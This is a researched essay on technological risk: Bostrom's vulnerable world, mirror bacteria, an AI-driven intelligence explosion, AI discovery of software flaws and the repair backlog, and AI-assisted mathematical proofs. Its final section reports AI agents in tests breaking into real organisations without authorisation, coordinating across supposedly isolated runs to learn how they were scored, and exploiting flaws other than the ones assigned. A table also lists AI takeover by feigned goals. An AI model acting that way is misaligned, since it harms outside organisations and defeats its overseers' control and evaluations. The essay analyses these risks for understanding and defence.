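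Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule helps create the people who want to destroy civilisation, so mass surveillance could make the danger worse. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is thin evidence. And if Bostrom's reasoning about halving is right, doubling the number of such people would raise the risk by only 5 or 10%, so totalitarianism would have to multiply their number many times over to matter much. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a forum essay, accepts for the sake of argument that black balls exist, but denies that worldwide surveillance would help.

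The claim about luck is also hard to test. No invention has yet devastated the whole world, which is some evidence that black balls are not common. Plenty of people could have survived to record such a disaster, because Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of the population. But this is weak evidence about technologies unlike any that people have built.

### Mirror life: a warning before the invention

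Biologists have identified one possible black ball that nobody can make yet. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating bacteria whose molecules are all mirror images of the usual ones. The 38 scientists behind the warning supported it with a 299-page technical report, according to The New York Times (2024).

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. Evolution can't produce one because it works in small steps and the molecules would all have to reverse at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one from synthetic parts.

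Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because living things recognise and attack bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably cause animals to produce antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would be unable to infect mirror bacteria, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Mirror bacteria might also find enough food, because many bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including people.

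Most of the group had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. The group judged that creating such bacteria was probably at least ten years away and would bring few benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to support such work, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of the building blocks for mirror DNA. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules to continue, because these molecules can't reproduce and may make good medicines.

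Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no remaining research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had joined them in a statement against creating such bacteria. The two scientists contrasted this with CFCs, which they said were regulated only after the damage was done. The contrast is slightly overstated, because the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, seven years before Farman's report. The two scientists also can't know about a secret project. But the case shows that researchers can give up one of their own goals because of a predicted danger.

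Scientists could safely publish the warning about mirror bacteria because building one would take many difficult and expensive steps. They also had time to act, because their article puts the technology 10 to 30 years away. If biology advanced ten times as fast, that would become one to three years.

### A century of progress in ten years

Whether people will have that much time depends partly on how far AI speeds up research. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that it will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Their argument goes like this:

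1. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.
2. AI companies can run about 25 times as many copies of a model of given ability each year, because their computing power for this grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves tenfold. That is growth of 2,400% a year, or 600 times the human rate.
3. AI will probably match the total human effort on the thinking involved in research within two decades.
4. Growth then continues. In a conservative scenario, without a feedback loop in AI software, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.
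5. A century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of it. This allows for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the figure up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.
6. Ten million is far more than 10,000, so they think a century in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down.

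The weakest step is the allowance for experiments, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for them. In Luuk's simulation, even choosing hypotheses perfectly still required about nine experiments in a row. Similarly, in Tadepalli's formula, if σ is 0.5, AI must be able to do about 96% of research tasks before total capacity can reach 600 times the human level. The last few per cent could easily be physical experiments.

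MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could use existing data, simulations and much better-designed experiments. They add that rapid progress in mathematics and computer science would raise the average rate of progress across fields even if medicine made none. They are right about the average, but developing new pathogens and tiny weaponised drones, two of the dangers they worry about, takes work in laboratories and workshops.

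To illustrate such a decade, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People walk on the Moon in 1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Manhattan Project, which took three years to build an atomic bomb, takes under four months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

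AI would speed up technology much more than human thought or institutions. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would simply play out faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of ordinary progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of a fixed schedule, they note that in 2020 almost a month passed between the announcement of trial results for Pfizer's COVID vaccine and the advisory meeting on its emergency use, possibly because the American regulator has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings.

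Problems would also pile up. Suppose the world faces one major challenge every ten years and takes five years to deal with each. Half the time, it has none to deal with. If challenges arrive ten times as often and each still takes five years, it has an average of five to deal with at once. Five years is optimistic, because governments took 13 years after Molina and Rowland's calculation to agree on an international treaty on CFCs.

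### The grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if how people handle it will greatly affect the value of present and future life, often through decisions that are hard to reverse. Their list is long because they expect rapid progress in many fields at once:

| Grand challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems pretend to share human goals until they can seize control |
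| Highly destructive technologies | one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar |
| Concentration of power | a dictator with robot soldiers no longer needs human supporters |
| Lock-in of values | a regime hands its principles to AI systems whose loyalty never wavers |
| AI agents and digital minds | one vote for each AI would give most power to whichever AI copied itself fastest |
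| Space governance | the first country to exploit the Solar System comes to dominate the rest without a war |
| New competitive pressures | countries that neglect safety grow faster than careful ones |
| Damage to collective reasoning | people stop listening to good arguments because AI can argue persuasively for anything |
| Abundance | enormous new wealth reaches only a few people |
| Unknown unknowns | new scientific or moral ideas overturn existing plans |

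Even useful technologies can be dangerous. If fusion power stations produced half as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Most of the challenges that more capable AI could create also include opportunities. For example, AI could check facts or help rival countries find agreements that benefit both.

### Why later AI can't solve everything

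MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for superintelligence to solve once it has been made safe. Searching for new drugs by hand for years will achieve little if AI can soon do the same search in days. They also see limited value in working now on technologies that will probably arrive late, such as machines that build objects atom by atom.

Other problems would come too early for more capable AI to help solve them. For example, a group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country. It would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

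Some opportunities disappear before superintelligence arrives. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the people in office when superintelligence arrives may have won their positions long before. Early rules can also last for decades. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has hardly changed.

Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country values its share of the world's resources by the square root of that share, so each extra slice matters less than the one before. A guaranteed fifth is then worth about 0.45, while a one-in-five chance of everything is worth 0.2. This difference could lead rivals to sign an agreement before the race is over, but the winner would no longer have this reason to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very challenging, and suggest that AI might help.

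Early work can also affect when people get help from AI and what kind they get. Rules on confidential data may prevent officials from using the best models, and changing those rules takes time. An AI adviser could flatter a politician or challenge their assumptions, depending on how its developers designed it.

### Reasons to expect people to cope

The physicist David Deutsch is much more optimistic about fast progress. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he built on Popper's ideas to argue that problems are inevitable but soluble. He argued that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they have the right knowledge, so every failure comes from not knowing enough. In his view, slowing down is also dangerous, because asteroids, diseases and other unforeseen problems will come anyway, and a society that has stopped learning will be less able to deal with them.

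This is a good argument against stopping research altogether, and Bostrom also opposes stopping. But a soluble problem can still do damage before anyone solves it, and Deutsch did not claim that success was guaranteed. For example, Moderna settled on its COVID vaccine design within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. By the time regulators authorised the vaccine in December, more than 1.5 million people had died of COVID.

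In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can have serious consequences to be especially slow to adopt AI. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice harm and adjust the rules.

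Slow adoption protects people less from deliberate attacks. A hospital has to train its staff and satisfy regulators before it uses a new system, but a criminal can start as soon as the system works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same AI, and that the best protection is often outside the AI system being misused, such as an email filter that catches fraudulent messages. This approach works well when defences are cheap and attacks do limited damage. It is less reassuring for a pathogen that could spread worldwide from one release.

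If the time from a laboratory result to widespread use fell sharply in medicine, energy and manufacturing as well as in software, or if governments faced several hard-to-reverse decisions in the same year, that would support MacAskill and Moorhouse. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if AI kept getting better at tests while most workplaces changed slowly and existing institutions dealt with new harms as they appeared. Comparing how quickly attackers exploit a new capability with how quickly defenders respond would be especially useful, because defenders could fall behind even while the rest of the economy barely changed. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right that adoption is slow but wrong about how much time there is to respond.

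### Preparing for unknown problems

MacAskill and Moorhouse think most future technologies may be ones nobody has imagined. People in 1925 could not have prepared specifically for nuclear weapons or computer viruses. A vaccine stockpile or a treaty has to target a particular threat, so preparing for unknown problems means building things that would be useful against many of them.

Monitoring can uncover urgent problems. The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone since the 1950s for general scientific reasons, and without those records Farman could not have shown how much had disappeared. But monitoring also produces false alarms. If only one of the 10,000 unusual signals a system examines each year is a real danger, and the system wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. The first response to an alarm therefore has to use few resources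 and be easy to reverse.

Reserve capacity, such as spare laboratories, factories, money and trained staff, becomes more valuable as the number of possible threats grows. Suppose there are ten independent threats, each with a 2% chance of happening in any year. A stockpile that works against only one of them has an 18% chance of being useful within ten years. A reserve that works against all ten has an 87% chance. But a general reserve usually works less well against any particular threat, and politicians are tempted to cut it when nothing has happened for years.

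Faster decisions would also help with almost any problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest building AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, letting civil servants use the best models, and training those civil servants before a crisis. But quick decisions can be worse, as Robert Kennedy feared. Governments can reduce that risk by settling in advance who is in charge, what that person may do, and when the emergency powers end.

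### When does a problem count as solved?

Ending an emergency requires people to agree that the problem is over, which is often hard. Governments signed the treaty on CFCs in 1987 and had largely ended production by 2010. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover only around 2066. One person could reasonably say that the treaty solved the problem in 1987, and another that the problem won't be solved until the ozone recovers.

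Greater capability can also bring back a solved problem. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, after more than two years without a natural case. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered by post. Smallpox was still extinct in nature, but that was no longer enough to ensure it would not return.

Bostrom distinguishes between closing a vulnerability and stabilising the world while it remains open. A vulnerability closes when affordable protection becomes available or when people lose the ability to cause the harm. Stabilisation lasts only as long as policing and international cooperation keep working. A government that mistakenly believed a vulnerability had closed might dismantle the institutions that were keeping people safe.

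Prevention is even harder to judge, because when a disaster doesn't happen, it's hard to tell whether it was prevented or was never going to happen. Programmers spent years repairing software that might have failed when the date changed to 2000. Little went wrong, and people still disagree about how much of the work was necessary.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments could also agree in advance on a test for when an emergency has ended, because once it starts, officials with special powers have a reason to say it is continuing, and companies whose products are restricted have a reason to declare it over.

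## 2026: problems that AI systems have brought to light

In 2026 AI systems began to find software flaws much faster than people could fix them. The systems can also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a month of tests at the company. When a user asked, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash machines over a network if they ran OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs searching OpenBSD for flaws cost under $20,000 in total.

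The improvement was sudden. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Engineers with no security training asked the model to find a flaw in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning.

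Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners who maintain important software, so that they could make repairs before similar models became widely available. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). In the same update, Anthropic said it was still holding the model back because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

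Outsiders could check little of this at first, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April and publishing the details would have helped attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The early severity ratings seem to have been too high. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. Still, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

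### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on Android phones, most cloud servers and supercomputers. In mid-October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search it for privilege-escalation flaws, which let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. Such a flaw is less dangerous than one that works from anywhere on the internet, because an attacker needs some access to the machine first, but it can turn a minor break-in into a complete one.

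Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how AI agents first picked out the 7% of the Linux kernel's 40 million lines that ordinary users can reach and that matter for security. Within 12 hours, other agents had found 2,308 possible flaws there, and further agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines. The last group wrote 1,169 working exploits for 948 distinct flaws. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted.

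The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. Hacking competitions have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for one exploit of this kind. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI's post reads partly like marketing for its next cybersecurity model, but nobody should ignore the results.

Other people had already found some of the same flaws. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, 61 of the 948 flaws had patches in the main version of Linux, 43 had patches in preparation and people were publicly discussing 299 more. If these groups don't overlap, and if none of the activity came from OpenAI's own reports, others already knew about 403 of them, or 43%, so an attacker with similar tools could probably find many of the same flaws.

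### From discovery to repair

A flaw stops being dangerous only after several people have done their part:

1. Someone reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. They report it privately to the maintainers, who look after the program. By custom, the details stay secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch is available if that comes first.
3. The maintainers write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything else, and release it.
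4. Companies that distribute the program, such as phone makers, add the patch to their own updates.
5. Users install the update.

The secrecy can fail before the patches are ready. A researcher had agreed to keep a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag secret until 12 May 2026, but a third party made it public on 7 May, when some patches were still missing (iTnews, *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Attackers were actively exploiting another such flaw from that spring, Copy Fail, according to UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026).

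Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Suppose a million machines have a flaw, and each week half of those still vulnerable install the patch. An attacker who needs eight weeks to write an exploit will find about 3,900 machines still vulnerable, while one who needs a day will find nearly all of them. OpenAI expects that less capable models, too, may soon be able to write exploits for flaws that are already public. It advises assuming that an attacker with enough resources and an ordinary account on an out-of-date machine has full control of it.

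### The repair backlog

If AI systems find 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 200, the number of open flaws grows by 800 a month and reaches 4,800 after six months. If maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, one found at that point will wait two years. Doubling the repair rate from the start would still leave 3,600 open after six months. But if 100 of each month's flaws are serious and maintainers always fix those first, no serious flaw waits much more than a month, however long the queue gets.

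Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, which makes it possible to calculate a repair rate:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
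| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, and maintainers patched about 100. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

In May, Anthropic said there were few patches partly because most of the 90-day periods had just begun. That can't be the main reason now, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws would still have been open more than five months later.

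The count may miss some repairs, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without independent review, so some may be false alarms, and maintainers may decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. But many flaws haven't reached the maintainers yet. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying he had several hundred possible Linux flaws that he couldn't report because he hadn't checked them.

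Most of the serious flaws also remained unpatched in May, when maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 high or critical ones that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic says such a patch takes two weeks on average, but that average can't include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

Linux has coped much better. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of its main developers, showed that the number of security flaws per release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes these as flaws discovered and says they are overwhelming developers, while TechSpot (2026) describes them as flaws fixed. TechSpot's description fits better because the kernel team normally gives a flaw an official number only once a fix exists. OpenAI's 948 flaws amount to about half of what the developers now fix in one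 release cycle of nine or ten weeks.

Most of these flaws are not emergencies. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed all 481 that the kernel team published in the first weeks of July and concluded that, in general, none needed an emergency patch, though a few were urgent for particular kinds of system.

Companies that repair their own code have also been quick. Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The main shortage is therefore of people, and it is worst in projects that depend on volunteers. AI can help write patches, and OpenAI's system drafted one for every flaw it found. But someone still has to check that each patch works, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed every one before sending it on.

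Holding back a model gives defenders only a limited head start. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, according to TechSpot. However, GLM-5.3 may be much weaker at writing exploits, which is harder than finding flaws.

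### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians now have a backlog too, of proofs to check and understand.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had proved this can happen when an outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down under a smooth outside force, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

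The force affects what OpenAI can claim. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution, and its official problem statement accepts a breakdown under a suitable smooth force. But such a proof would not settle whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, which many mathematicians care about more. Genewein and colleagues call OpenAI's result a proof, but they cite OpenAI's own preprint, so the citation is not independent verification. As of December 2026, it is safer to treat the result as a serious claim than as an established theorem.

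On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that they include results related to two of the Clay Institute's prize problems, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and the other a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Many of the manuscripts come with a Lean proof that software can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

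The manuscripts therefore can't all be trusted equally. If a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, someone only needs to check that it proves what the title claims. Otherwise, an expert has to read it. If each of the 722 manuscripts took a referee two weeks, reading them all would take one person about 28 years. Even if 95% were correct, about 36 would be wrong, and readers would not know which ones.

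### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on a single line. These points determine how far the number of primes below x can differ from a standard formula that estimates it. If the hypothesis is true, the error for large x is less than

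√x · ln x / 8π.

For the primes below 10^100, this means that the formula is right to about 46 digits.

Alpöge also claimed to have proved the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a wider family of functions. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler area of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. According to Kahn, Anthropic had not yet released the model he used.

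Alpöge published a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean, but no proof for people to read. He had a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He admitted that he wasn't an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The checking took about a day, though the Hindustan Times article had suggested it could take weeks. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified "both the statement and the proof", Mint reports. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the proof through several independent checkers, one of which took 28 minutes and another just over three minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He also checked statements related to the generalised hypothesis, which don't appear in the passages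 Mint quotes from the joint certificate. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

As of December 2026, the proof is correct as far as anyone can tell, but it hasn't won the prize. The Clay Institute requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

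Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, says he proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis without AI after twelve years of work. His proof has no Lean version, so when Clubic's *Claude aide un chercheur à proposer une preuve de l’hypothèse de Riemann* described it in November, it was too early to judge.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean has a small central program called the kernel, which accepts a step in a proof only if the step follows from an axiom, a definition or something the kernel has already accepted. A kernel that works properly rejects any mistaken step, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

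The kernel itself could have a bug, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof also come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument. Gödel's second theorem means some trust in the axioms is still necessary, but mathematicians already rely on them.

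A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement is the one people intended. For example, someone trying to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, might write "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept an easy proof, since every even number is 1 more than an odd number, but that proof wouldn't help settle the conjecture. A hidden extra assumption can also let Lean accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended result. This is why Sutherland confirmed that the proof was of the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it, and that it used only Lean's three standard axioms.

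The check also doesn't show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians want to know why because the idea behind a proof often solves other problems, as Alpöge hoped Stepanov's would. A shorter proof may help them find that idea. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 500 lines a day, the original would take about 139 working years to read and the new one about 30 weeks. Lean can check the short version just as strictly, but its ideas may not be clearer, because shortening a program can easily make it harder to read.

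People can use a theorem before they understand its proof. Many published results depend on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the hypothesis holds for the functions involved. A checked proof for those functions would remove that condition, even if nobody could follow the argument.

### Old questions and new ones

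Humans posed all the famous problems that AI systems were claimed to have solved in 2026. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list of prize problems in 2000. OpenAI's staff, not its agents, decided to search Linux.

AI systems do often pose smaller questions. A proof of 17 million lines contains a huge number of intermediate statements, and each had to be suggested before it could be proved. The agents in the Linux search chose which parts of the kernel to examine. Genewein and colleagues also mention a system in which agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compare each other's hypotheses. But in all these cases a person set the overall goal, and the smaller questions mattered because they helped to reach it.

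It is much less clear whether an AI system can come up with a question that other researchers will want to spend years on. The agents tested on two unpublished AI papers had promising ideas but didn't pursue them. The evidence is also biased towards answers, because a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would be recognised as important at once, while a good new question may take decades to be recognised. A fairer test would be to give mathematicians questions from both people and AI systems, without saying which were which, and see which ones they were working on a few years later.

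For now, most of the new problems come from the answers AI systems produce. Someone has to work out why the Riemann proof works, and others have to decide which of the 722 manuscripts deserve an expert's time. These tasks are less urgent than patching a flaw.

Some AI researchers did see the Riemann proof as urgent for another reason. According to Kahn, they argued that a system able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also make large improvements to AI models. The proof is some evidence for this, but Lean can check a mathematical argument in minutes, while testing a new way of training a model can take months and a great many chips.

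### The conduct of the systems themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

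The problem also occurred at Anthropic, which disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Part of the cause was human error in how Anthropic had set up the tests.

Weaker models had not caused incidents on this scale, partly because they weren't good enough at hacking. Suppose agents try something forbidden in one run out of 1,000, which is 1,000 times in a million runs. If 1% of the attempts succeed, there will be 10 incidents, and if 60% succeed, there will be 600. The agents' tendency to break the rules is the same in both cases. A company could therefore have overlooked this tendency for years, until the agents became capable enough to cause many incidents.

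A milder version appeared during OpenAI's work on Linux, on machines set up for the purpose. In an early run, agents reported 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 used a different flaw from the one OpenAI had assigned. OpenAI tightened the rules and added an independent check. Checking was easy because each result could be compared with its assignment. On a longer and vaguer task, it can be hard to say exactly what an agent had permission to do.

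OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, but neither company can patch this problem the way developers patch a flaw in Linux. They can restrict what agents can reach, monitor their behavior and test them more. Anthropic has published a test called Siren, which, according to thezvi, places agents in one of 26 closed environments and checks whether they try to get out when tempted.

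Such tests can find a problem but can't easily show that it is gone. If a company sees no escape attempts in 10,000 runs, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a million runs, that would still allow up to about 300 attempts. The calculation also assumes agents behave the same in real work as they do in tests.
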